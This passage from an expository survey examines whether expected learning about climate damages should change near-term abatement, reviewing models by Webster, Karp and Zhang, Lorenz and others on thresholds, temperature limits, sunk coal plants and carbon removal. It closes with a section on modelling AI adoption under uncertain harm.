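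The direction can reverse. Suppose later abatement costs a₂²/2 and a new technology would halve this cost. In the example where θ is 0 or 0.8, the technology is worth 0.08 to a society that learns nothing and 0.16 to one that learns the truth. It is worth more to the society that learns because that society can use it heavily if climate change is harmful and leave it unused, at no loss, if climate change is harmless. Expected learning therefore strengthens the case for early policies that encourage innovation.

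Now suppose that θ is 3 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and that abatement cannot exceed 1, the level at which no emissions remain. Without learning, the society will abate fully and the technology is worth 0.25. With learning, there is a 20% chance that it will not abate at all, so the technology is worth only 0.20. Here, learning weakens the case for early action. A similar limit may explain the reversal in Webster's experiment, where later policy can be no stricter than the strictest option on a list, though Webster attributes the reversal to the balance of regrets.

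This experiment shows that learning can matter, but not how much, because 0.9 is close to the largest possible strength and nobody had estimated the true one. Later work left that question open. Webster, Santen and Parpas (2011), in *An approximate dynamic programming framework for modeling global climate policy*, built a version of DICE with seven decision points in which abatement lowers the expected cost of abatement in the next period. This link raised optimal abatement at every stage. But cheaper future abatement is a reason to start early even without learning, and Webster and colleagues did not compare results with and without learning.

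The same caution applies to the political interaction that Webster added in 2008. Governments find it hard to change course, so Webster added a penalty that rises with the square of the change in policy between periods. Even a slight penalty raised the best carbon tax for 2010 from zero to $5 per ton of carbon. But such a penalty would give a government that planned to tighten its policy later a reason to start sooner, even if it expected to learn nothing new. When Webster halved the cost of abatement, which made a strict early policy attractive, the penalty lowered the best initial tax.

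A fixed temperature target also strongly links today's emissions to later choices, because each tonne we emit now leaves less room for emissions later. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, found that the learning effect in DICE depends strongly on whether policy has to meet such a target or balance costs against damages.

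In 2000, Webster thought it premature to conclude that the prospect of learning is irrelevant to near-term policy, and called the models of the time "inadequate for addressing this question". That seems right, though the fitted equations suggest a stricter requirement than Webster's. Even a strong interaction between today's choice and tomorrow's marginal costs may produce no learning effect if it works the same way whatever we learn. The model needs interactions that depend on what we learn, for example through a technology that is valuable only if damages prove severe.

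Webster also doubted that the debate over whether to act now or wait to learn is really about learning. People who want to wait tend to expect mild damages and expensive abatement, while people who want to act now tend to expect the opposite. These expectations would lead them to different policies even if they agreed that nobody would learn anything more.

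## Karp and Zhang: what changes when information keeps arriving

In most of the models so far, information about damages arrives once, and society then makes its final decision. Real governments get new evidence every few years and can revise their policies each time. Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, proved that in their model, every further opportunity to learn lowers the best level of abatement now. They also reported that expected learning cuts abatement by 15–20%, which would be a substantial effect, but this figure is hard to reconcile with their equations.

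### A new observation every decade

In the model, a regulator chooses emissions x for each decade. Emissions bring a benefit of ax − bx²/2, so the cost of abatement rises with the square of the cut. A fixed fraction of the carbon stock S survives into the next decade, and the stock does damage of

(G/2)(S − S̄)²ω

where S̄ is the pre-industrial stock, G is the slope of marginal damages and ω is a random shock that averages 1. The regulator knows everything except G. At the end of the decade, the regulator sees the damage and the stock and can work out Gω, but can't tell whether a bad decade came from a high G or from bad luck.

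The regulator's belief about the logarithm of G follows a normal distribution. After each decade, the new estimate is a weighted average, in logarithms, of the old estimate and the value implied by that decade's damage. In the calibrated model, the first observation gets half the weight, the second a third and the third a quarter. If the central estimate of G is 1 and the first decade's damage implies a value of 4, the estimate rises to 2. If the second decade's damage also implies 4, the estimate rises only to about 2.5.

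As in Epstein's theorem, the revised estimates of G must average to the original one, so the prospect of learning doesn't change the damages the regulator expects.

### Why the power to adapt lowers abatement

A regulator who will never learn more can ignore the uncertainty about G and use its average, because damage is proportional to G. A regulator who expects to learn can emit more after good news and less after bad news, which limits the harm from today's emissions, as in the two-period warming example with squared damages. Karp and Zhang compare expecting to learn to being more optimistic about damages, because the ability to respond reduces the loss from bad news and increases the gain from good news.

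Karp and Zhang's earlier working paper, *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2001), gives figures for the strength of this mechanism. They measure damage by the share of world output that a doubling of carbon dioxide would destroy. If the regulator knows that this share is 0.3%, the best tax in the first decade is about $5 per ton of carbon. It is $22 for a share of 1.33%, $52 for 3.6% and $174 for 21%. The tax rises less than in proportion to damages, increasing 33-fold from the lowest share to the highest while damages increase 70-fold.

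Suppose the share is either 0.3% or 3.6%, with equal odds. With the same parameters, a regulator who never learns which it is acts on the average, 1.95%, and sets a tax of about $31.10. A regulator who will learn the answer after ten years sets a tax of about $29.50. Damages are twelve times as high in the severe case as in the mild one, but expecting to learn which is true lowers the tax by only 5%, because the tax is nearly proportional to damages over this range.

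Karp and Zhang extend the two-period result to many periods by induction. They show that one opportunity to learn lowers the expected harm from an extra tonne of emissions, and that each additional opportunity lowers it further. The proof covers fast and slow learning and allows for the discovery that damages are enormous. But it requires quadratic costs and damages, and they warn that learning could have the opposite effect with other functions.

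The model also has no floor at zero emissions, but such a floor would be irrelevant here, as it was in Kolstad's growth model. Karp and Zhang found that the regulator would want to emit nothing only if it believed that doubled carbon dioxide destroys more than 61% of world output. The most pessimistic expert in the survey they used said 21%. In 1,000 simulated histories where the true figure was 42% and the regulator's initial estimate was 1.33%, the regulator never reached the point of wanting zero emissions.

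The model also has no sunk abatement capital, so two irreversibilities can't be cancelling each other. In related work, Karp and Zhang let investment lower the cost of later abatement. They expect learning to reduce that investment too, because learning lowers the harm the investment would prevent.

### How large is the cut?

For their numerical results, Karp and Zhang used a discount rate of 3% and a carbon stock that decays by about 0.8% a year. They set the uncertainty about damages to match a survey of experts, whose average estimate of the loss from doubled carbon dioxide was 3.6% of output. They then held the expected damage fixed and varied how uncertain the regulator was, which separates the effect of learning from that of expecting worse damages.

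Karp and Zhang report that expected learning lowers first-decade abatement by 16%, 19% and 20% for low, moderate and high damages. In the moderate case, a regulator who expects to learn would cut emissions by about 8% instead of 9.8%.

We can check these figures against the model's equations. Suppose that the regulator will discover G exactly after the first decade. Nobody in the model learns that fast, and in this model slower learning always has a smaller effect, so the result is an upper limit. Using the published parameters and averaging over the regulator's initial beliefs gives the last column:

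| Expected loss from doubled carbon dioxide | Best cut in emissions without learning | Reported reduction in abatement | Largest reduction the equations allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of output | 2.4% | 16% | about 1% |
| 1.33% of output | 9.8% | 19% | about 4% |
| 3.6% of output | 23.4% | 20% | about 6% |

The reported effects are several times too large, and they hardly depend on the level of damages, although the equations imply that they should. When expected damages are low, the tax is almost exactly proportional to them, so anticipated learning has very little effect on it.

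The 2001 working paper fits the equations much better. With essentially the same calibration, Karp and Zhang found that expected learning lowered the optimal emissions cut from 9.8% to 9.6%, or about 2% less abatement. They called the effect "extremely small" and suggested that the hope for better science may be a red herring in debates about current policy. Five years later they called the effect significant. The earlier figure is more credible unless the later simulations used a setting missing from the published parameters. Karp and Zhang proved the direction of the effect algebraically, so it doesn't depend on these simulations.

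### Abatement after bad news

The learning effect concerns two regulators who hold the same beliefs today, only one of whom expects to learn. Once news arrives, their beliefs differ, and that alone makes their abatement differ. Relative to no learning, learning eventually raises abatement if the regulator started out too optimistic and lowers it if the regulator started out too pessimistic.

Karp and Zhang simulate a regulator who expects a loss of 1.33% when the true loss is 3.6%. In the first decades, this regulator emits slightly more than one who will never learn. The regulator tightens policy as evidence comes in, and within about fifty years the expected carbon stock is very close to what it would have been if the regulator had known the truth from the start. Learning here leads to more abatement in the later decades, but that is not a reason to abate more at the beginning.

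Such a late correction seems to work because the carbon stock changes even more slowly than beliefs do. In the 2001 version, the regulator's estimate takes fifty years to close 80% of its gap from the truth, and 210 years to close 95%. But for the first fifty to seventy years, the best path for the stock is nearly the same whether the loss is 1.33% or 3.6%. This is reassuring only if damages rise smoothly, since Karp and Zhang note that the model doesn't apply if damages become catastrophic above some unknown level of carbon.

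### When policy changes what we learn

In the cases so far, the regulator's choices do not affect how fast information arrives. Economists call this *passive learning*. Under *active learning*, policy also affects how much information society will have later, and the regulator takes this into account.

Karp and Zhang compared the two in 2001 and found virtually no difference in first-decade emissions. But the comparison couldn't have shown one, because under the damage formula above, the regulator observes Gω whatever the size of the carbon stock, so emissions don't affect what the regulator learns. The 2001 model was supposed to have active learning, but it uses the same formula apart from a factor of two. In their 2006 paper, Karp and Zhang class learning under this formula as passive. They add that if the random shock were added to the damage instead of multiplying it, a larger stock would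 make G easier to detect. The regulator would then learn more if emissions were higher.

van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015), in *Optimal learning on climate change*, argue that cutting emissions is the better experiment. They consider someone who isn't sure whether people or natural forces such as the sun are warming the planet. Such a person often wants to wait for more evidence before cutting emissions. But if emissions and temperature both keep rising steadily, the two explanations predict much the same thing, and waiting may settle little. A sharp change in emissions would separate them.

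Their model has two periods and a limited stock of fuel, set at 1. People burn c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and their utility in each period is the logarithm of the amount burned. If people cause the warming, each period's temperature rises by 7 times the fuel burned in that period. If the warming is natural, it rises by 2. In both cases, random weather adds or subtracts up to 0.6. One of the paper's figures uses these values. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely.

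Someone who expects to learn nothing burns 0.29 in each period. At that level, both explanations predict a rise of between 1.4 and 2.6, so the temperature record can't distinguish them. If people burn 0.20, the human explanation predicts a rise of between 0.8 and 2.0. The two ranges then overlap by half, so there is a 50% chance that the observed rise rules out one explanation. At 0.11 or less, the ranges don't overlap, and the observed rise is certain to show which explanation is true. Burning more can be just as informative, since 0.37 gives the same 50% chance as 0.20.

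But people who burn a lot in the first period have less fuel left if they learn that burning it is harmless. Given this, the best first-period choice is to burn about 0.12. This is less than half of what the doubter would burn without learning, and less than the 0.14 that a person convinced of the human explanation would burn.

Norway had something like this experience with acid rain. In the 1960s, people disputed whether pollution was making its lakes acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions anyway, the acidity fell after some years, and most of the doubters changed their minds.

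In this model, even passive learning lowers emissions, the opposite of what Karp and Zhang found. A doubter who is certain to learn the truth, whatever they burn, chooses emissions of 0.24 instead of 0.29. This effect comes from the limited stock of fuel in van Wijnbergen and Willems's equations, although they attribute it to the irreversibility of emissions. Harm is proportional to total emissions, so early emissions don't make later ones more harmful, and Webster's condition for a learning effect would fail if the two periods didn't share the fuel. If there were more coal than anyone wanted to burn, passive learning would have no effect, and with quadratic benefits like Karp and Zhang's, raising emissions would be as good an experiment as cutting them.

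Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite evidence that temperature responds faster to a fall in emissions than to a rise, which is another reason to prefer a cut. An experiment with more emissions could also cross a dangerous threshold. Their argument also depends on assuming that current emissions reveal nothing about the cause of warming. They take this assumption from a prominent sceptic, and people who already find the evidence convincing have much less to gain from the experiment. The model shows that sceptics of this kind should favour cutting emissions, but they leave the size of the cut to more realistic models.

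### Paying for better observations

Society can also learn faster by paying for better measurements, without changing its emissions. In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes add this option to a version of DICE in which a decision-maker sets a carbon tax every year and learns about climate sensitivity from the temperature record.

Karp and Zhang write climate sensitivity as 1.2/(1 − f), where f measures how strongly the climate system amplifies warming. The initial belief about f is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Climate sensitivity is 3.4 °C at the mean of f, 5.5 °C one standard deviation above it, and 13 °C two standard deviations above it. Modest uncertainty about f therefore gives climate sensitivity a *fat tail*, in which extreme values are unlikely but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

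If v is the variance of the belief about f, one more year of observations changes it to v′, where

1/v′ = 1/v + (kT)²/n

Here T is the warming so far, n is the variance of the noise in the temperature record and k is a constant. The formula includes both ways of learning actively. Emissions speed up learning by raising T, and better instruments speed it up by reducing n.

But better instruments can't remove the natural variability of temperature, which makes up almost two thirds of n. In the simulations, it takes 51 years to halve the relative uncertainty about climate sensitivity with existing instruments, and 45 years with the best ones. (*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, from 2025, likewise indicates that new observations can soon pin down warming over this century but not the eventual, equilibrium response.)

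The best carbon tax for 2015, in dollars per ton of carbon, depends on learning as follows:

| Damages | No learning | Passive learning | Learning with paid-for observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE damages | 39.0 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Damages that rise very steeply at high temperatures | 201.2 | 56.4 | 43.2 |

With standard damages, passive learning lowers the tax by about 4%, close to what Karp and Zhang's equations allow. With steep damages, it lowers the tax by 72%.

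The fat tail explains most of the difference. The decision-maker initially assigns a probability of about 4% to a climate sensitivity above 10 °C. With steep damages, this possibility dominates the calculation, and someone who will never learn more has to insure against it for ever. Learning shrinks this tail quickly, because warming at a moderate rate is strong evidence against extreme values. Under passive learning, the probability falls to 0.9% by 2055 and to 0.02% by 2105.

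The 72% is probably too high. In the main simulations, the true climate sensitivity is always 3 °C, so the evidence is always reassuring eventually. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a single true value exaggerates the effect of learning. By 2015, the decision-maker who learns has also seen ten years of data, though that data shrinks the variance of f by less than a tenth. This decision-maker is also being compared with a society that would never revise its estimate of climate sensitivity. Still, even a much smaller effect would be an exception to the usual finding that learning hardly matters.

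Hwang and colleagues also conclude that society should spend about $340 billion in the first year on observing the temperature, compared with roughly $450 million a year now. This figure is a poor guide to the value of information, because the decision-maker in the model stops investing once measurement errors fall below a chosen level, which caps first-year spending at $341 billion. Making that level ten times stricter raises the best spending to $3.4 trillion, and making it ten times looser lowers it to $34 billion. We can infer that better data are worth far more than they cost in this model, but not how much to spend on them.

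### Calculated effects and asserted ones

People often state the direction of the learning effect without calculating it. O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006), in *Learning and climate change*, describe a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emission cuts. Karp and Zhang's results are consistent with this, since their regulator still abates substantially while learning. But the consensus is weaker than the claim that expected learning calls for larger cuts. Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite O'Neill and colleagues for that stronger claim, which conflicts with the numerical results of Ulph and Ulph, Karp and Zhang, and Hwang and colleagues.

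Newer computational methods can solve much larger models, but finding out whether anticipated learning changes optimal near-term abatement still requires running the same model with and without learning. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches students to solve climate models with neural networks, which can handle many more uncertain quantities than older methods. It also covers Bayesian learning about climate sensitivity.

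*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines alternative versions of the economy, the climate and climate damages from several integrated assessment models. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and that of the best policy for whichever version proves true. This policy cuts emissions faster, mainly because of uncertainty about economic growth and damages. But the analysis explicitly leaves out learning and sequential decisions, so the faster cuts are an effect of uncertainty alone. A policy-maker who could later find out which version was true and change course might abate either more or less at the start.

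## Thresholds, polluting plants and carbon removal: what makes learning matter

In most of the models so far, damages rise smoothly with warming. A society that gets bad news late has already done some harm, but it can limit the rest by cutting emissions further. That may not work for some parts of the climate. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and beyond some point the ice would keep melting even if temperatures returned to normal.

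### A threshold with unknown consequences

Lorenz and three co-authors tested whether such a threshold makes anticipated learning matter (Lorenz 2011, *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*). In their integrated assessment model, MIND, society divides its investment among fossil fuels, renewable energy, research and ordinary capital. Both kinds of energy get cheaper as firms build more capacity.

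In the first case, with smooth damages, learning the true damages in 2030 was worth as much as a permanent 0.09% rise in consumption. Learning climate sensitivity as well was worth 0.45%, about three and a half times what climate policy was worth without learning. But less than 2% of these gains came from preparing for the information before it arrived, and nearly all the rest came from responding to it afterward.

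This null result counts against two of the earlier explanations. Gollier and colleagues suspected that logarithmic utility hides the learning effect, but MIND assumes higher risk aversion (η = 2). Webster thought that most models lacked links between today's choice and later costs. MIND has several, since experience and research both make later abatement cheaper. The result isn't a clean test of either explanation, because MIND differs from the older models in other ways.

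Lorenz and co-authors then added a threshold at a known temperature. In Fisher and Narain's model the chance of catastrophe rose gradually with the stock of gas, but here nothing happens until society crosses the threshold. Crossing it either does no harm or permanently reduces output by a fixed share, such as 10%, and society learns in a given year which is the case. They set the probability of the harmful case so that the average loss is always 1.5% of output.

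A small example shows why it matters when the news arrives. Suppose a society will cross a threshold in five decades unless it abates by 2 units in total before then. Abating by *a* units in one decade costs *a*². Crossing the threshold causes harm of 2 with probability 0.2 and no harm otherwise.

Without learning, the society can avoid the threshold by abating 0.4 in each decade, at a total cost of 5 × 0.4² = 0.80. Crossing costs 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 on average, so the society abates nothing and crosses. If it expects news, it can abate x in each decade beforehand, then stop if the news is good or increase to y if the news is bad. An extra unit of early abatement costs 2x for certain and saves 2y if the news is bad, so the cheapest plan has x = 0.2y.

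| When the news arrives | Abatement per decade before the news | Abatement per decade after bad news | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 decade | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| After 2 decades | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| After 3 decades | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| After 4 decades | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The later the news arrives, the more the society has to do beforehand to keep the option of stopping short of the threshold. If the news takes four decades, keeping that option costs 0.44, which is more than the average harm from crossing, so the society gives up the option.

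MIND behaves in much the same way when the threshold lies between 2 and 2.3 °C, a range society would cross if it learned nothing. If society learns early, it can wait for the information, and even emits slightly more beforehand. If it learns somewhat later, it makes extra cuts in advance so that it can still avoid the threshold. In the main case, if it learns after about 2040, it crosses the threshold whatever it learns. Lorenz calls the period between learning early and learning too late the "anticipation window". The window lasts a decade at most, but when society learns within it, nearly all of the value of information comes from the cuts made in advance.

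The window is narrow because society in MIND can change its emissions very quickly. When Lorenz and co-authors limited the yearly change to represent political and social obstacles, the window moved closer to the present and became much wider. With a limit below 1% a year, it vanished because society could no longer avoid the threshold. It also nearly vanished when society could not expand renewable energy, because early cuts became too expensive. Expected learning therefore matters most when society can cut emissions, but only slowly.

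Expecting to learn about a threshold can also be a reason to abate less. If the possible harm in the small example is 5 instead of 2, crossing the threshold does 1.0 of harm on average, so a society that will learn nothing avoids it by abating 0.40 in each decade. A society that expects news after one decade abates only 0.10 in the first, because it may find out that the threshold is harmless. In MIND, expected learning also lowers early abatement when the threshold is at 2.75 °C, which society would avoid even without news.

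Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, had already found that anticipated learning can change emissions significantly. Their threshold is the carbon dioxide concentration at which the Atlantic circulation that warms north-western Europe might shut down, and it depends on climate sensitivity. Keller, Tan and colleagues (2000), in *Preserving the Ocean Circulation*, concluded that damages from such a shutdown would justify a considerable reduction in future emissions even if they were below 1% of world output. That reduction is an effect of the threshold itself, which could justify cuts even if nobody expected to learn anything.

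Thresholds meet the stricter form of Webster's condition because the link between early and later abatement depends on what society learns. If crossing the threshold proves harmful, each early unit of abatement saves a more expensive one later, but if crossing proves harmless, it saves nothing. Thresholds are therefore an exception to the null result, but in MIND the exception requires a threshold at a known temperature and complete information about it arriving in the right decade. Nobody knows the temperature or the date, and a government that prepared for many possible dates would probably prepare less than is optimal in the model for the best-timed one.

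### A limit that society has to keep

Many governments have adopted a temperature limit, such as 2 °C, instead of weighing damages against costs. Studies with fixed limits often find that expected learning justifies much larger early emissions cuts, but this conclusion depends on exactly what the limit requires.

In the earlier warming example, a society emits e₁ in the first period and e₂ in the second, and abates by 1 − e in each. We now leave out damages and assume that abating by a costs a²/2. To stay below its temperature limit, the society can emit a total of 1.5 if climate sensitivity is 2 °C, 1.0 if it is 3 °C and only 0.3 if it is 4 °C. The three sensitivities are equally likely.

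Suppose the society accepts at most a 50% chance of breaking the limit. Without learning, it can emit 1.0 in total, since it then breaks the limit only if sensitivity is 4 °C. It abates by 0.50 in each period. With learning, it knows before the second period whether it will break the limit. The chance is then either 0 or 100%, so the society has to keep the limit in every case. Because it can't emit less than zero later, it can emit at most 0.3 in the first period if it is to keep the limit when sensitivity is 4 °C. Early abatement therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

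Other versions of the limit give other answers:

| What the limit requires | Early abatement without learning | Early abatement with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Society keeps it with certainty | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| At most a 50% chance of breaking it, judged again after the news | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| At most a 50% chance of breaking it, judged only before the news | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Expected learning raises early abatement only in the middle row. If a society must keep a fixed limit with certainty and will never learn more, it must always act as if sensitivity were 4 °C, so expecting to learn more lets it abate less early on. Learning can still appear to increase early abatement under a fixed limit if we compare the 0.70 with learning to the 0.50 planned when sensitivity is known to be 3 °C. That comparison combines the effects of uncertainty and learning. Some of the published results may do the same,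 since Golub and colleagues describe them as showing lower emissions "with uncertainty and learning".

Matthias Schmidt, Lorenz and two co-authors object to these results in a chapter of Lorenz's thesis. They argue first that meeting a limit such as 2 °C with certainty is either impossible or enormously expensive, so a model that requires certainty doesn't represent what governments have promised. But limiting the probability of failure instead also has problems.

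One problem is that information can have a negative value. In the middle row, the society's expected cost is 0.25 without learning and 0.43 with it, so it would be better off not learning. This happens because the model counts the cost of keeping the limit after bad news but ignores the benefit. Another problem is that learning can make the limit impossible to keep. If the world had already emitted too much to keep the limit at a sensitivity of 4 °C, it could still meet the 50% standard today, but not after learning that sensitivity was 4 °C. The model would then have no solution.

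The rule in the last row avoids both problems, but few people would want the policy it recommends. The society keeps within the limit if sensitivity is 2 or 3 °C, but stops abating altogether if it is 4 °C, the worst case, because it had judged the chance of failure acceptable before learning the sensitivity.

Schmidt and co-authors propose minimising a weighted sum of the cost of abatement and the probability of crossing the limit. The weight represents how much extra risk society would accept to save a given amount of money. Information then never has a negative value. Crossing the limit now has a finite cost, like crossing the threshold in the five-decade example, so expected learning may raise or lower early abatement. I think their objection undermines fixed limits as evidence for a large learning effect, although governments may have good reasons to use such limits for other purposes.

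### A target that is worth adopting only if the world can drop it

Schmidt also co-wrote Golub and colleagues' review, which values a strict target as an option. Their $35 trillion target loses $3.5 trillion on average if it is permanent and gains $7.75 trillion if the world can switch to a looser one in 2050. The $11.25 trillion difference comes from the one-in-four chance that climate sensitivity proves low, in which case switching avoids a $45 trillion loss. There is also a one-in-four chance that it proves high, in which case keeping the target is worth $123 trillion.

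This calculation shows that the strict target passes a cost-benefit test only if the world can drop it later. Measuring the learning effect requires comparing every target the world might adopt. Suppose a medium target costs $10 trillion until 2050 and is then worth $50 trillion, $20 trillion or −$10 trillion if climate sensitivity proves high, medium or low. Its expected net value is $10 trillion if it is permanent and $12.5 trillion if the world can drop it. The medium target is the best of these targets with or without the option to drop it, so the learning effect is zero, even though the option turns the strict target from a loss into a gain.

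The example also lets the world loosen its policy in 2050 but never tighten it. Suppose a world that started with the loose target could switch to the strict one in 2050 by paying $40 trillion to catch up. It would do so only if climate sensitivity proved high, so starting loose would be worth ¼ × (123 − 40) = $20.75 trillion, far more than the $7.75 trillion from starting strict. Starting strict would be better only if catching up cost more than $92 trillion.

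Golub and colleagues report that a long tail of very large avoided damages makes the option more valuable and justifies an aggressive interim target. But if the world can still tighten its policy later, the same tail also makes a loose start more valuable. Raising the $123 trillion by $40 trillion adds $10 trillion to the value of each plan. The case for a strict start therefore depends on how hard it is to catch up later, which Golub and colleagues assume in their option calculation.

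### Coal plants are sunk investments too

Sunk costs can be a reason to cut emissions early, although this debate usually treats them as a reason to wait. Society may regret its coal plants if climate change proves severe, just as it may regret its wind farms if climate change proves mild. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2019) studies when an economy should stop building fossil-fuel power plants, using a model that extends DICE with separate clean and polluting energy sectors. In this model, if polluting plants can't be converted to other uses, society should stop building them earlier, and emissions fall sooner.

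Suppose a coal plant costs 100 and earns 15 in its first year. It wears out at 4% a year, the interest rate is 5%, and a future carbon price will make the plant worthless. If owners could convert plants back into money at any time, they would keep building until the carbon price arrived, because first-year earnings of 15 exceed the 9 in interest and wear. If they can't, a new plant has to earn back the whole 100 with interest before then. That takes about ten years, so construction has to stop about ten years before the carbon price arrives.

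In Baldwin and colleagues' model, existing plants earn unusually high returns for a while after construction stops, which compensates their owners for later losses. Returns then fall, reaching zero once some of the plants stand idle. Coal mine owners may react to an expected carbon price in the opposite way, by selling more coal before it arrives, and the effect on power plants would offset part of that increase.

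The effect appears only if climate policy is strict enough. Under a mild policy, the need for coal plants probably shrinks no faster than the plants wear out, so nobody wants to convert one. With a 2 °C limit, investment in coal plants has to end very soon.

Baldwin and colleagues call their result an "irreversibility effect", but it is different from the one that Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, described. Their model has no uncertainty, so it has no learning effect. Another invented example adds one. A coal plant costs 100 and, after subtracting the harm from its emissions, will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with even odds. Building it now gains 10 on average. Waiting to find out its worth costs 10 in lost output, but society then builds the plant only if it is worth 160, so the average gain is ½ × 60 − 10 = 20. Expected learning is therefore a reason to delay building the plant.

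The same calculation applies to a wind farm that will be valuable only if climate change is severe. A country that needs the electricity can't delay building both plants, and expecting to learn more is then a reason to build whichever one it could more easily sell, close or convert. Running old plants for a few more years may be better than building either, much as Kolstad suggested for firms that face a temporary carbon tax.

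In the small abatement model, new coal plants tighten the upward limit, because a country with many of them can't raise its abatement quickly. With even odds and both limits at 0.2, the learning effect was zero. If new coal plants tighten the upward limit to 0.1, the best first step with learning rises from 0.40 to about 0.43. A model that includes only sunk abatement capital misses this effect, so it overstates how much sunk costs favour delay.

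### Taking emissions back

If society could remove carbon dioxide from the air at a reasonable price, an early tonne of emissions would never do more harm than it would cost to remove, even after the worst news about the climate. This limits how much society could regret its early emissions.

In the warming example with severities of 0 (80%) and 5 (20%), the best early abatement was 0.67 without learning, and 0.50 with learning and no way of removing gas. At that level, an early unit does harm of 2.5 if climate change is severe. Now let the society remove any amount of gas in the second period at a price of 2 per unit, twice what it pays to cut its last unit of emissions. The condition for the first choice becomes

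1 − e₁ = 0.2 × 2, which gives e₁ = 0.60

so early abatement falls to 0.40. At a price of 1.5 it falls to 0.30, and at any price above 2.5 removal makes no difference. In the example with severities of 2 (95%) and 22 (5%), expected learning slightly raised early abatement, from 0.86 to 0.87. With removal at a price of 2, it lowers it to 0.84. A society that learns nothing wouldn't use removal at these prices in either example, so removal changes the best first step only when the society expects to learn.

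In *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions*, Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues (2023) modified DICE to account separately for the costs of carbon removal. They found that large-scale removal allows society to cut emissions more gradually. Under the best policy, annual removal peaks at roughly the amount of carbon dioxide the world now emits each year. These results don't show how much of the change in policy depends on expected learning. They also warn against using removal as an excuse for delay, since the best policy still requires very demanding emission cuts.

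The real industry is far smaller than that. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) report in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that the world removes 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5% of gross emissions, and that 99.9% of this comes from established methods that mostly use forests and soils. Newer methods, such as biochar and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, remove 0.002 billion tonnes a year, which the world emits in about 24 minutes. These methods have been growing by 40% a year, and at that rate they would reach a billion tonnes a year in the mid-2040s. But existing projects and those under construction would bring them to only 0.008 billion tonnes a year by 2030, and in recent years developers have built just 20% of their planned capacity.

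Estimated costs of carbon removal range from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne, and for most methods the upper estimates exceed $200. At $200 a tonne, removing one year of the world's emissions would cost about $9 trillion. How much each method could eventually remove is just as unclear. *Costs and Potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates from less than 1 billion to several tens of billions of tonnes a year. Forests are among the cheaper options, but a fire can release their carbon.

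Carbon removal caps the cost of having emitted too much, but for now the cap is high and applies to only a small part of what the world emits. A model with unlimited removal at a modest price makes emissions look more reversible than they are, while a model with no removal this century probably makes them look less reversible than they are. Society also can't expect to have a large removal industry ready when bad news arrives unless it starts building one beforehand. As with the clean technology in Webster's experiment, expected learning may therefore favour early investment in removal even where it favours smaller early cuts in emissions.

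Plans for keeping temperature limits now also rely on carbon removal. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5 °C in the coming decade, so the world can meet this target only by using large-scale removal to bring temperatures back down. That could reverse much of the warming, but not necessarily the damage. In Lorenz's threshold model, the losses continue even if the temperature falls back below the threshold, so removal helps only if society uses it before the temperature crosses it.

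## Economic models of learning about harm from AI

Economists have also modelled how fast society should develop or adopt AI while it is still learning how harmful AI is. In most of the climate models, what society learns about damages does not depend on how much it emits. But society may discover some of AI's harms only by using it, so the prospect of learning can be a reason to adopt AI sooner.

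### Adoption while the evidence comes in

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, where a planner decides whether each sector keeps an old technology or switches to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may lead to a disaster, in which many of its uses turn out to be harmful. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random time. The planner then wants to return every sector to the old technology, but each sector using the new one has probability η of being unable to switch back.

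Every quiet year makes the planner more optimistic, however many sectors have switched. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which a coming disaster strikes, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should use the new technology if the extra output it gains this year is greater than

μλ × η × (the present value of what a stuck sector would lose)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of one in the first year is about 1%. If it struck, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new technology improves by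 3.8% a year.

Solving the rule with these numbers, the first sectors switch to a more capable technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. But the most dangerous sectors have to wait longer, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is optimal "because this enables greater learning". But they don't compare the best first step with and without learning, and their equations imply that expecting to become more optimistic doesn't change that step. Until a disaster strikes, a sector can switch back at any time, so adopting the technology this year doesn't restrict next year's choice, and only this year's chance of disaster matters. A planner who was surprised by each year without a disaster would follow the same path as one who had expected it. The model therefore doesn't meet Webster's condition for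 a learning effect, that today's choice must change the costs or benefits of tomorrow's.

What the planner actually learns strongly affects later adoption. If the planner kept assuming a 1% annual chance of disaster, the first sectors would switch after 37 years instead of 18 in the slower-growth case, and 30% of sectors would never switch. Gradual adoption in this model is a response to risk and to news as it arrives, so we can't count it as an effect of anticipating that news.

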